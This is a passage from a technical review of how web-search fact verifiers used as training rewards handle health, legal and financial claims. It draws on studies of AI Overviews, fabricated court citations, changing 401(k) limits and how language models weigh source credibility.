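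Agnoli, Barna and colleagues at Northwestern University (2026) measured both support and accuracy in *Does the Citation Matter?*. In September 2026, they searched Google for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. For each question, physicians had listed the points a good answer should include and the errors it should avoid. Google returned an Overview for 96.4% of the questions.

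The sources were much better than in the Tokyo study. The most-cited domain was the US National Institutes of Health, with 12.5% of the citations in Overviews and 12.1% of the top five ordinary results. Overviews cited commercial publishers somewhat more often than the ordinary results did (2.0% against 1.4% for WebMD) and leading hospitals less often (4.7% against 8.0% for the Cleveland Clinic). Overviews scored slightly lower on four of six standard criteria for health websites.

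This is mildly good news for a verifier like VeriScore, which reads ordinary results, but it matters how many results the verifier reads. Across all topics, Xu and colleagues found that the first three ordinary results came from slightly more credible domains than the Overviews' citations, while the first ten, the number VeriScore takes, came from slightly less credible ones.

Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had a usable citation, give or take about 12 points. This is far below Xu's 94.8% for health, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, so the gap doesn't show that Overviews got worse between April and September. The HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and many were clinically demanding, whereas Xu used trending searches. The teams also used different checking software and divided the answers differently.

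GPT-4.1 graded the Overviews for accuracy against the physicians' lists. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points and lost most of the others through omissions. In 2,065 cases the physicians had named a specific wrong or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The Overviews made such a claim in 22.2% of those cases. A broader test, which checked only whether the answer contained any factual error, passed 93.4% of the Overviews it covered, including some that had made one of the named errors. A verifier with a general instruction to look for contradictions could easily miss the same mistakes.

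The share of supported statements in an Overview was almost unrelated to its accuracy score (correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations scored about as well on accuracy and completeness as those with them (40.4% and 39.2%). Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the cited pages may be out of date, that Google's Gemini model may rely mostly on its training, or that it may generate the text first and look for citations afterwards.

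That result is worrying for a reward that counts supported claims, because such a reward relies on better-supported answers being more accurate. But the result doesn't test this directly, since the Northwestern team checked each statement only against the pages Google had attached to it, while a verifier runs a new search for each claim and may find a better page. The checking software also disagreed with human coders on 19 of 100 statements, and errors at that rate would hide a weak relationship. For short, single questions, the correlation between support and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.06.

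### A false claim about pancreatic cancer

In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of health advice in AI Overviews. Search Engine Journal reports that the newspaper tried a range of health searches and asked health organisations to review the results. One Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect". According to LiFO's Greek-language article *Η επισκόπηση AI της Google μπορεί να θέσει τους ανθρώπους σε κίνδυνο*, she explained that a patient who followed the advice might take in too few calories, struggle to gain weight and become too weak for chemotherapy or surgery.

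Google replied that many of the examples it received were incomplete screenshots. It said the ones it could assess linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It later switched off Overviews for certain medical searches, according to Stuff (2026).

Going by the rules of the two verifiers described earlier, VeriScore might never check this claim, because "people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods" is advice, which its extractor skips. If the policy model instead writes "doctors recommend a low-fat diet for people with pancreatic cancer", VeriScore would probably treat the sentence as a statement of fact and send it to the search engine. The Washington verifier reads the whole answer, so its input would include either version. The same investigation also found an Overview that wrongly listed the Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. Both systems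 should pick up that claim because it is a statement of fact.

The search could return pages about healthy eating, weight loss or pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas), which commonly advise limiting fat. This advice also sounds plausible for pancreatic cancer, because the pancreas makes enzymes that digest fat, and fatty meals can cause digestive trouble in people who lack them. But specialists worry more about patients losing weight, so they want them to eat enough calories and can prescribe enzyme capsules to help with digestion.

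The table applies VeriScore's definitions to the false claim and to its opposite, that specialists advise these patients not to avoid high-fat food.

| Pages in the search results | Verdict on the false claim | Verdict on its opposite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diet pages that recommend low-fat food for pancreatic cancer | Supported | Contradicted |
| Pages on healthy eating or pancreatitis only | Inconclusive, or supported if the verifier overlooks the difference | Inconclusive, or contradicted for the same reason |
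| Specialist guidance only | Contradicted | Supported |
| Specialist guidance and diet pages that disagree with it | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

If the verifier follows its definitions instead of going with the majority, a false claim earns no credit when one specialist page contradicts it, even if nine diet pages repeat it. But a correct claim also loses its credit if one diet page contradicts it. When the results are mixed, neither claim adds to the reward, so training doesn't favor the true one.

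The Washington reward is stricter, because any contradiction reduces the whole answer's reward to 0. Suppose the policy model writes eight answers to a question about living with pancreatic cancer, and the stored pages give conflicting advice about fat. Four answers recommend a low-fat diet, two correctly advise against one, and two don't mention diet. If the verifier marks both kinds of advice as contradicted and finds no other contradictions, only the two answers that don't mention diet earn 1. The average reward is 0.25, so before any division those two have an advantage of +0.75, while the four wrong answers and the two right ones all get −0.25. Training would then teach the model to leave diet out, which is safer than giving the wrong advice but doesn't help a patient who is losing weight.

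If the Overview did link to reputable sources, as Google said in its reply, the error may have come from a sound page about a different disease, such as a hospital's advice on pancreatitis. A list of approved domains would not exclude that page, so the verifier would have to detect the mismatch.

### Claims that have no single verdict

Many claims that patients make, unlike the advice about fat, are not specific enough for a specialist to call wrong. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, asked five clinical experts to check health claims from Reddit. The experts saw the full post, a summary of the claim's patients, treatment and outcome, and ten abstracts of randomised trials that a search system had chosen as the closest matches. After two rounds of practice and revised instructions, all five judged the same five claims, which gave 25 verdicts.

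In 20 of the 25 cases, the expert found no relevant abstract. Where the experts did find evidence, they often disagreed about what it showed. Their agreement on whether the trials supported the claim was 0.12, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It fell to −0.18 when they could also use their own clinical experience.

Some of these claims will never be tested in a trial. One concerned grapefruit and the epilepsy drug oxcarbazepine, a combination that may be impractical to test in patients. Other trials would be unethical, such as one that assigned people to smoke, or would produce results that nobody needs. Five claims are a very small sample, and the experts saw only trial abstracts. A drug label, clinical guideline or textbook might have settled some of the questions, so 20 out of 25 probably overstates how many claims can't be checked.

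Even with a better library of sources, the experts would still disagree about what some claims mean. A woman with ADHD wrote that herbs "are proven to be helping with regulating the cycle". Some experts took this to mean easing menstrual symptoms, others skipping periods. She also said that her medication seemed to stop working in the last ten days of her cycle. The experts thought this premise was wrong, but disagreed about whether a false premise should count against the claim about herbs. Another poster asked whether pineapple juice helps with sinus inflammation in cystic fibrosis, without saying whether relief should come within an hour or after months.

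A web-searching verifier is likely to return a label for such claims more often than the experts did, because it isn't limited to trials and can use the many wellness pages about pineapple juice and inflammation. If a snippet matches the sentence, the verifier can label it "supported" without settling what "helps" means or which patients the page is about. The claim about fat has the same gap. It might apply to every patient with pancreatic cancer, or only to those who feel ill after fatty meals and haven't yet started enzyme treatment, and a doctor might advise the two groups differently.

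Joseph and colleagues conclude that medical fact-checking should be a conversation in which the system finds out what the person wants to know before offering evidence. The rewards from Meta and Washington do not include this step.

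## Legal and financial claims checked against general explainers

Most legal and financial claims hold only for a certain place, period and type of person. Lawyers in Leeds and Denver would give different answers about what an unmarried partner can claim after a separation, and both could be right, whereas specialists in the two cities would give a patient with pancreatic cancer much the same advice about dietary fat. Explainers for general readers tend to drop some of the conditions on a legal or financial claim, or mention them once in a heading that the search snippet leaves out. A verifier that compares wording can then find support for a claim that is false for the person who asked.

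The policy model can drop the conditions too. Suppose a woman mentions that she lives in Glasgow and asks what she can claim from the partner she has just left. The model answers "you have no claim on his savings", and the extractor turns this into "an unmarried partner has no claim on the other partner's savings". Under VeriScore's definition, a claim should include identifying details such as time and place, but the extractor may not carry Glasgow over from the question. If the claim and the page both omit the condition, they match more closely than they would if the page had stated it.

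### Living together in England and Wales

Living together gives a couple in England and Wales no general legal status, according to the House of Commons Library's *"Common law marriage" and cohabitation*, but many people there believe that couples who live together for long enough become "common-law" husband and wife. *A fairer end to relationships* (2026), a British government consultation paper on family law, defines this myth as the mistaken belief that unmarried couples gain rights similar to those of married couples by living together for a time or having a child. *What do couples need to know about the current law on cohabitation?* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites a parliamentary committee's finding that 46% of people held a version of the myth.

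No single statute sets out unmarried couples' rights, but the government's paper lists the relevant Acts. The Matrimonial Causes Act 1973 gives courts their powers to divide money on divorce. For unmarried couples, a 1996 Act on trusts of land covers disputes over a house, the Children Act 1989 covers payments for their children, and a 1975 Act covers claims on a dead partner's estate. A lawyer knows that the 1973 Act doesn't help unmarried partners because it applies to spouses. A verifier that retrieved it would have to infer this from what the Act leaves out, whereas one line in an explainer can contradict the myth that unmarried partners have the same rights as spouses.

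General explainers are probably enough to check the common-law marriage myth in its usual form. Parliament's library, Mishcon de Reya and the legal charity The Transparency Project all reject it, and The Transparency Project adds that English law has never treated cohabitants as married. Even IsItLegalDB's *Is Common Law Marriage Legal in United Kingdom*, an unsigned page that appears to follow a template, gets the main answer right. If a claim names England and uses the phrase "common-law marriage", VeriScore would probably find these pages or similar ones and label the claim contradicted.

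The claim is harder to check when it mentions neither the country nor the phrase, as in "After twelve years together, partners can ask a court to divide their property." In Australia, couples who have lived together for two years can usually ask a court to divide their property roughly as it would for a divorcing couple. An Australian page would therefore support the claim, even if the policy model was answering someone in Manchester.

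A page that corrects the myth can still mislead if its details are wrong. IsItLegalDB treats the United Kingdom as one legal system and states that cohabiting couples "remain unprotected under family law". But the House of Commons Library explains that cohabitants in Scotland can make limited claims against each other when they separate or when one of them dies. The woman in Glasgow may therefore have a claim, yet the page, which is broadly right about England, would support the false answer that she has none. The page also attributes a 2022 report on cohabitation to the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. A committee of MPs published that report, and the Commission's own reports came out in 2007 and 2011.

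The law may also change. In June 2026 the government proposed giving some financial rights on separation to couples who have lived together for at least three years, or who live together and have a child. These rights would be narrower than those of divorcing spouses. The proposal is not law, and the government has promised legislation only "when parliamentary time allows". A news story about it may match the claim "couples in England gain financial rights after living together for three years" almost word for word, with only "would" to show that the claim is false. IsItLegalDB's title refers to "the 2026 Policy Reforms", although its text correctly says that Parliament has enacted nothing.

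If Parliament passes the reform, many pages that now correct the myth will be out of date, and a verifier may reject true claims about the new rights until the pages' owners revise them.

### A filing rule that Pennsylvania does not have

A condition can also disappear when a writer compresses the rules of fifty states into a list. Above the Law's *Google's AI Summary Invents State Ethics Rules* (2026) describes a case from Pennsylvania, where two bar associations published a joint advisory opinion in 2024 on lawyers' use of AI. Some judges have issued orders on AI for their own courtrooms, but no statewide rule requires lawyers to disclose that they used it.

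A blog post by Paxton.ai, a legal AI vendor, listed Pennsylvania as a state that "Mandates explicit disclosure of AI use in all court submissions", starting in August 2024. Google's AI summary presented this as the law and cited the post among its sources. Brian Alenduff, a consultant who tracks such rules, believes the error started with the post. A second vendor's site, Twinladder.ai, repeats Paxton's language, but it is unclear whether the claim there came from Paxton or from Google.

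Joe Patrice, who wrote the article, notes that the ordinary results below the summary showed there was no mandatory policy. VeriScore uses those results, not the summary, so it would have some evidence against the claim and, by its own definitions, should label it inconclusive. But the blog's sentence gives the state, the duty and the date together, much as the claim does. The bar associations' opinion counts as a contradiction only if the verifier infers that an advisory opinion can't create a filing requirement.

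Posters on Reddit's main legal-advice forum are supposed to say where they live, so a thread may include the location that a blog post leaves out. But the location is usually in the question and the rule in a reply, and a two-line snippet will seldom show both. It also won't show whether the person who replied has any legal training.

### Legal research tools without the open web

Better sources do not by themselves solve the problem of place and date. The best evidence is *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study by Stanford and Yale researchers published in a law journal in 2025. It tested three AI research tools sold to American lawyers: Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. These tools search the companies' own collections of cases, statutes and expert guides, which exclude content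 farms and forums. The companies had claimed that their tools avoided invented answers, and LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them in advance so they couldn't pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Seventy questions depended on jurisdiction or time, such as whether employers in one group of states must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Another 80 were general research questions, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The team entered the questions by hand and checked whether each answer was accurate and supported by its sources.

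Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool each gave false or wrongly sourced answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Westlaw's tool did so nearly twice as often as the other two, and answered 42% of the questions accurately, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI usually failed in a safer way, by giving an incomplete answer. More than 60% of the time, it declined to answer, missed the question or gave no proper source. All three tools made fewer errors than GPT-4 without a search tool.

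A sound source can support an outdated claim, as an example from a trial run before the main test shows. Someone asked Lexis+ AI which standard courts apply to abortion restrictions. It gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned but that describes the old *Casey* standard. A verifier that checked the answer against *Reynolds* would find support for it.

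Magesh and colleagues explain that most search systems for language models choose documents by how similar their text is to the query. In law, two almost identical passages can apply in different states or decades, or only under special conditions. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned a case involving a man called William Luther, probably because the names and the word "judge" matched.

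The study also defines support more strictly than VeriScore does. If a tool cites a document from the wrong jurisdiction, the researchers count the answer as "misgrounded" and therefore as a hallucination, even if the document contains exactly what the answer claims. They acknowledge that computer scientists would usually call such an answer grounded. VeriScore's "supported" is closer to that usage, since the claim it checks might not name a jurisdiction.

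These figures are not error rates for web verifiers, because the tools wrote whole answers to deliberately varied and often difficult questions, while a verifier judges one short claim at a time. They also date from the first half of 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. The study is relevant here mainly because these errors occurred without any weak web pages. A laboratory that removed every content farm from a verifier's results would still have to match each rule to the right place and date.

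### Court cases that never happened

An invented court case should be easy to reject, because a real decision has a name, a court, a date and usually a published text. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known example, two New York lawyers submitted at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge asked for copies, they gave him opinions that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

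The judge attached the text of one of the fake cases, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his ruling as an appendix, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both added the full text to their databases, with links from it to other citations. Within days they replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. Both now put warnings on decisions that discuss invented citations, though they have sometimes linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation number.

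*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, collects such decisions. It covers rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. It had 116 entries in late May 2025, according to a blog post by the software developer Willison (2025), and 1,455 on 17 May 2026, according to Charlotin's page. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill. Among the American cases recorded by June, about 60% involved people representing themselves and 40% involved lawyers.

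The growth is partly due to courts and Charlotin now looking more closely. The UNC Law Library warns that the count includes only cases in which someone noticed the error and the court reported it. Charlotin counts court decisions, so the database doesn't measure how many web pages repeat invented cases, and most filings never appear in a search engine. The database does show that models produce convincing case names and citations often enough for a verifier to encounter them, and that courts can put these names online when they expose them as invented.

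A court can also fail to notice fake cases. Willison quotes an Above the Law report about an American trial judge who issued an order based on them, apparently by approving one side's draft without checking it. Until an appeal court stopped the order, a verifier that trusted court documents above all others could have taken it as evidence that the cases were real.

A small test suggests that software may describe fake legal cases as real even when a court opinion identifying them as fake is easy to find. In *Doppelgänger Hallucinations Test for Google Against the 22 Fake Citations*, Chad Ratashak searched Google for the titles, in quotation marks, of 22 cases that a Missouri appeal court had listed as fictitious in 2024. Every search returned the Missouri opinion, usually at or near the top. Ten searches also produced an AI Overview, and five of these described the fake case as real. For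 the other 12, he opened Google's AI Mode, which described the fake case as real seven times.

One Overview included courts' descriptions of "Weber v. City of Cape Girardeau" as a fictitious citation, but then presented the case as "a real, published opinion". Ratashak found that the invented summaries usually had no basis in the linked sources, so better search results wouldn't have prevented them. He runs a consultancy that advises on AI, he ran each search once, and Google has changed its models since late 2025. The test is best read as a warning that retrieving the right page doesn't guarantee an accurate summary.

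A newly invented case is a different problem because no judge has exposed it yet. Like the invented regulation mentioned earlier, it would not be penalized by the Washington team's reward. VeriScore should mark it unsupported, unless it matches it to a real case with a similar name. Ratashak saw Google do this with "In re Mears", a fake Iowa case from 2022. The first Overview described the case as real and linked to a genuine 2013 case involving someone named Mears.

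### A contribution limit that changes every year

Many figures in personal finance change on a fixed schedule, and the old ones stay online. A 401(k) is an American workplace retirement account, and each autumn the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announces how much employees may pay in the following year. The IRS raised the standard limit from $23,500 to $24,500 for 2026 (*401(k) limit increases to $24,500 for 2026, IRA limit increases to $7,500*, 2025). Percival (2026) reported for Newsweek, in *401(k) contribution limit rises for 2027*, that a year later the IRS announced a further rise to $25,500 for 2027.

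The limit also depends on age. Workers aged 50 or over can add "catch-up" contributions if their plan permits them, and the allowance is larger for people aged 60 to 63. Axios' *IRS raises 401(k) limits by largest amount in two years* (2025) gives the extra amounts for 2026 as $8,000 and $11,250. The three age groups therefore have three different ceilings in 2026, and including the years on either side brings the total to nine.

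| Year | Under 50 | 50 to 59, or 64 and over | 60 to 63 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $23,500 | $31,000 | $34,750 |
| 2026 | $24,500 | $32,500 | $35,750 |
| 2027 | $25,500 | $34,000 | $37,250 |

Each figure in the table is correct for someone. Suppose a 40-year-old reads in a policy model's response in spring 2026 that she can pay in "up to $23,500 this year". That is $1,000 too low, but newspapers, banks and payroll companies had good reason to publish the figure from late 2024 until late 2025. Many of those pages are still online, though nobody appears to have counted them.

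Whether the verifier accepts the claim depends largely on how the extractor handles "this year". A language model has today's date only if its input includes it. If the extractor writes "the 401(k) limit for 2026 is $23,500", the IRS announcement contradicts the claim, and most news reports should too. If it writes "the 401(k) employee limit is $23,500", every page about 2025 supports it. The verdict should then be "inconclusive" if the search returns pages from both years, but it would be "supported" if the search returns ten pages that all date from 2025.

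Even the official page includes the outdated figure. The IRS wrote that the limit had "increased to $24,500, up from $23,500 for 2025". A careless verifier could treat this sentence as a match for a claim that uses the old limit, and cite a government page as support, even though the sentence contradicts the claim.

Preferring the newest page helps for most of the year but fails towards the end. Percival's article, published on 13 November 2026, led with the 2027 limit, though contributions made that week were still subject to the 2026 limit. For about the last seven weeks of the year, the newest pages tend to highlight a figure that doesn't yet apply. Early in the year, two limits can apply to individual retirement accounts (IRAs), because savers can usually contribute for the previous year until the tax deadline in April. In early 2026, the limit was $7,000 for 2025 contributions and $7,500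 for 2026 ones.

Forecasts can also stay online after they are out of date. 401(k) Specialist's *2027 401(k) Contribution Limit Projected at $25,000* reported a March forecast by Milliman, an actuarial firm. The title identifies the figure as a projection, but the summary states that the maximum "will increase $500 from $24,500 in 2026 to $25,000 in 2027". The actual limit turned out to be $25,500. Filtering out content farms wouldn't remove this page, because it comes from a respectable trade publication that reported the forecast properly. A snippet containing only the summary sentence would therefore support the wrong limit.

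Outdated figures do more harm in training when the store of documents is fixed, like the one the Washington team used. Suppose researchers collect pages in October 2025 and train a model on them the following spring. If neither the answer nor the pages name the year, an answer of $24,500 conflicts with the stored pages and earns 0, while an answer of $23,500 can earn 1. Training would then push the model away from the correct figure, $24,500, even though every page was accurate when it was collected.

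Some conditions depend on income. Explainers often describe traditional 401(k) contributions as a way to reduce the current year's tax bill. But according to Percival, workers who earned more than $155,000 from their employer in 2026 must generally make their 2027 catch-up contributions from after-tax income. A general explainer would support the claim that a 55-year-old surgeon's catch-up contributions will lower her tax for the year, but if she is well paid, the claim would probably be false.

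### CNET's article on compound interest

Financial explainers can also contain plain mistakes, even on well-known sites. In late 2022 CNET, a technology site with a personal-finance section, began publishing articles that an AI tool had written and editors were supposed to check. After other journalists revealed the practice, CNET reviewed the articles and corrected 41 of 77, as The Verge reported in January 2023. Corrections can be minor, so not all 41 articles necessarily contained false financial claims.

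The best-known error was in an article explaining compound interest. According to Gizmodo, the article implied that a savings account with $10,000 at 3% a year would earn $10,300 in interest after one year. The account would earn $300, bringing the balance to $10,300. The article also stated that one-year certificates of deposit, a type of fixed-term savings account, compound interest only once a year, but the frequency varies. Gizmodo counted at least five significant errors in the article.

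A verifier could plausibly miss the first of these, because many correct pages use the same example with the same deposit, rate and final figure. The false claim differs only in how it describes the $10,300. A report archived by the AI Incident Database points out that the article was so basic that it would have appealed only to people who knew very little about finance, who were the least likely to spot the mistake.

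Current models seldom make that sort of arithmetic error, and CNET paused its use of the tool in January 2023. But the article carried the name of an established publisher, and an editor had supposedly reviewed it, so a verifier that judged it by its domain would probably have accepted it.

### Two consumer tests of money and legal answers

The closest equivalent to the medical audits is a pair of tests by Which?, a British consumer organisation. In the first, it asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights in September 2025, and it published the results that November. It used a British internet address and a clean browser each time. Experts, including advisers from its money and legal helplines, marked 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with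 ChatGPT at 64%. These scores combine all five criteria, so a score of 64% doesn't mean that 36% of the answers were wrong.

Several of the errors came from missing conditions. Some British broadband providers have signed a voluntary code that lets customers leave without a penalty if speeds fall short of what the provider promised. Google's AI Overview and Meta AI gave answers that extended this right to every contract. ChatGPT gave an answer that described travel insurance as mandatory for trips to Europe's Schengen area, but only people who need a visa must have it, and UK residents don't need a visa. In each case, a page that described the rule correctly for one group could support a false claim about another.

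The testers also deliberately used a false figure when they asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both accepted the false figure and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the rules. A web search would easily contradict the figure, but if the answer only advises how to divide the money, VeriScore's extractor may find no claim about the limit to check.

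In 2026 Which? tested the free versions of five tools on 15 personal-finance questions. Accuracy scores ran from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. Copilot and Google's Overviews both gave capital gains tax rates that had stopped applying in October 2024. When a question about travel insurance didn't mention the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini described a rule under which insurers look back 60 to 180 days for existing medical conditions, and ChatGPT cited American websites for it. British insurers generally ask about conditions from at least the past two to five years.

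Which? also recorded some of the sources. ChatGPT linked to a Reddit thread on council tax reductions. Google's Overviews linked to an Instagram video about ISAs and a YouTube video in which an American enthusiast promoted shares. But Which? didn't publish a count of good and bad sources, so these examples don't show how common such links were. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative. OpenAI said its own tests of ChatGPT with search switched on gave different results, so some of the errors may have come from the model's memory rather than from web pages.

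Some medical studies have classified thousands of cited links, but no comparable audit appears to exist for legal or financial questions. The evidence in these two fields consists mostly of individual errors that someone noticed. These errors show how a missing place or date can mislead a web-based system, but not how often this happens.

These tools can sometimes answer questions about changing figures well. In the 2026 test, the value of the state pension was among the three questions that the five tools answered best, although the amount normally rises every April. The government publishes the rate in plain words on a free page, and newspapers repeat it each year. A verifier probably has a much better chance of checking a figure like that correctly than a claim about an unmarried partner's rights, which depend on several Acts and on whether the couple live in Scotland.

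## How verifiers judge the credibility of a page

A search about an unmarried partner's rights can return pages from the House of Commons Library and a law firm alongside an unsigned template page. A verifier's ability to tell them apart depends partly on the information it receives. VeriScore uses search snippets, while the Washington team's verifier uses passages from the pages. Some newer fact-checking systems also attach a reliability label, such as "high" or "low", often based on site ratings from a service like Media Bias/Fact Check.

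### What language models find convincing

In an early experiment, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein showed models only the text from web pages, without addresses or dates. They collected contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on both sides. They gave models, including Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, one paragraph that answered yes and one that answered no, told them to use only that text, and recorded which paragraph each answer agreed with.

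For every model except GPT-4, paragraphs that closely matched the question convinced the model markedly more often. When the researchers edited the paragraphs, adding scientific references or a more neutral tone either made no difference or made them less convincing, but adding an opening line that said the text was about the question made them convince the model substantially more often. Search-optimised pages often do something similar by using the searcher's question as a heading.

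Those models are now old, and they weren't shown the sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) told models where the information came from. They invented people, buildings and companies, so that the models couldn't already know the answers, and made pairs of tables about them that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much this changed the model's answer. Of the 13 open models they tested, 11 preferred both government bodies and newspapers to both private individuals and social-media users.

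The name of a source affected the models' answers, but repetition affected them more. When two social-media users gave the same table and a government body gave a different one, all 13 models preferred the users' table. They did the same when one user's table appeared twice. When the researchers listed both users above a single copy of the table, the models went back to preferring the government's. Instructing the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. A verifier that reads ten snippets may have the same problem, because several explainer pages can repeat a figure in nearly the same words, whether or not they copied it from one place.

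The experiment also casts doubt on whether verifiers follow VeriScore's rule that a claim is inconclusive when the search results disagree. Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with "Can't be answered" as a third option. The two tables contradicted each other and nothing else could settle the question, yet nine of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 13%. Llama-3.1-70B, which is closely related to Meta's verifier, gave it about 42%. A real verifier may do better, because these models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning or VeriScore's definitions. But a verifier that accepts a repeated false claim would give credit for a statement that its own definitions call inconclusive.

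### Answers from pages that nobody opened

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, on 225 facts that had changed after its training ended. Luna searched the web every time but answered without opening any page in 53.6% of cases. In one test, the researchers gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and confirmed the claim, citing PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. PayPal's website was a good source for the question, so a high reliability label would not have prevented the error.

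Overall, Luna still judged 97.5% of the claims correctly when it gave a verdict, compared with 55.7% without search. To compare models fairly, the researchers gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same ten results for each fact. Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened. Differences between the models may explain part of this gap, because some opened pages far more often than others. A separate test on athletes who had changed clubs gives stronger evidence. When the model gemma-4-31b had to find the right page itself, it accepted the outdated club in 14 of 50 cases, without opening a page in any of them. When the researchers gave it the page, it made no such errors.

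A verifier like VeriScore depends on what the search snippets contain. In Walters and colleagues' own results from Brave Search, the snippets contained the current fact for 45 of 50 finance questions, such as a company's latest quarterly revenue, but for only 5 of 62 questions about new wording on American drug labels. A verifier limited to snippets would therefore leave most true claims about the new drug wording unsupported. It would find the current fact more often for finance questions, but the snippets also contained the outdated value for 22 of those 50.

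### More verdicts and more wrong ones

A model can base a verdict on search results even when they don't settle the claim. To measure the effect, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025, *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*) had GPT-4o write news stories with deliberate errors, extracted 697 claims by hand and checked each one themselves. GPT-4o then judged the claims, first from memory and then with up to five Google results from Serper, the service VeriScore uses.

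Search reduced the share of claims left without a verdict from 45% to 16% and raised the share judged correctly from about 50% to 71%. But it also raised the share judged wrongly, from 4.7% to 13%. The table separates true claims from false ones.

| What GPT-4o did | Without search | With search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted a true claim | 143 | 112 |
| Rejected a true claim | 4 | 24 |
| Gave no verdict on a true claim | 18 | 29 |
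| Accepted a false claim | 29 | 68 |
| Rejected a false claim | 206 | 381 |
| Gave no verdict on a false claim | 297 | 83 |

Search mostly helped GPT-4o reject false claims. A reward like Meta's counts accepted claims, and search made those less reliable. GPT-4o accepted 172 claims without search and 180 with it, but the share of accepted claims that were false rose from 17% to 38%. That share would be lower for an ordinary answer, because the researchers had made sure that most of the claims they tested were false. The claims were also about news and local events, and newer models may handle poor search results more carefully.

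Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results and 27 to faulty reasoning. In the other ten cases, the search returned nothing and GPT-4o gave a verdict anyway. They suggest that the empty results may have prompted it to guess that the claim was false. Their count has no category for pages that were relevant but unreliable, so it doesn't show how many errors came from weak sources.

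### Swapping the reliability labels

A reliability label is the most direct way to tell a verifier that a source is weak. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, measured the effect of such labels with a test called TRUSTSWAP. The test gives a model a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with its text, its web domain and a trust label (high, medium, low or unknown). The model returns a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a yes or no on whether it needs to search further. The researchers then swap all the high and low labels, change nothing else, and run the model again. Because the model always picks its most probable next word, any change in the output comes from the labels.

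Of the 1,584 claims, 984 came from AVeriTeC, which pairs real-world claims with web evidence, and 200 came from SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with research abstracts. The other 400 came from CONFACT, a set of claims with conflicting evidence that Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) built for *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*.

Su and colleagues think a label should change a model's confidence and its requests for more evidence, but never its verdict. As they wanted, models became less confident and asked for more evidence when the swap lowered trust, and did the reverse when it raised trust. This held in 49 of 50 comparisons for each of these two outputs, across five models, three collections and two sets of instructions.

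The swap often changed the verdicts too. The researchers counted only cases in which the model's confidence was at least 0.7 before or after the swap. In these cases, it changed 4–23% of verdicts for the Qwen3 models and 16–50% for Veri-R1, a small model that He, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained to search for evidence and check claims. They used GRPO to train the verifier itself, rewarding it for giving the correct verdict, citing the right evidence and following the required format. The reward didn't depend on the reliability of sources because the model searched a collection that they assumed to be trustworthy. Su and colleagues tested Veri-R1 with their own instructions and outside its usual system, so the 50% doesn't measure its performance in normal use.

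The next table gives the results for AVeriTeC with instructions that explain the labels but not how to use them. A reversal is a switch between "supported" and "refuted". The other changes are to or from "not enough information".

| Model | Verdicts changed | Reversals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-4B after GRPO | 8.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-8B after GRPO | 15.0% | 2.6% |
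| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% |

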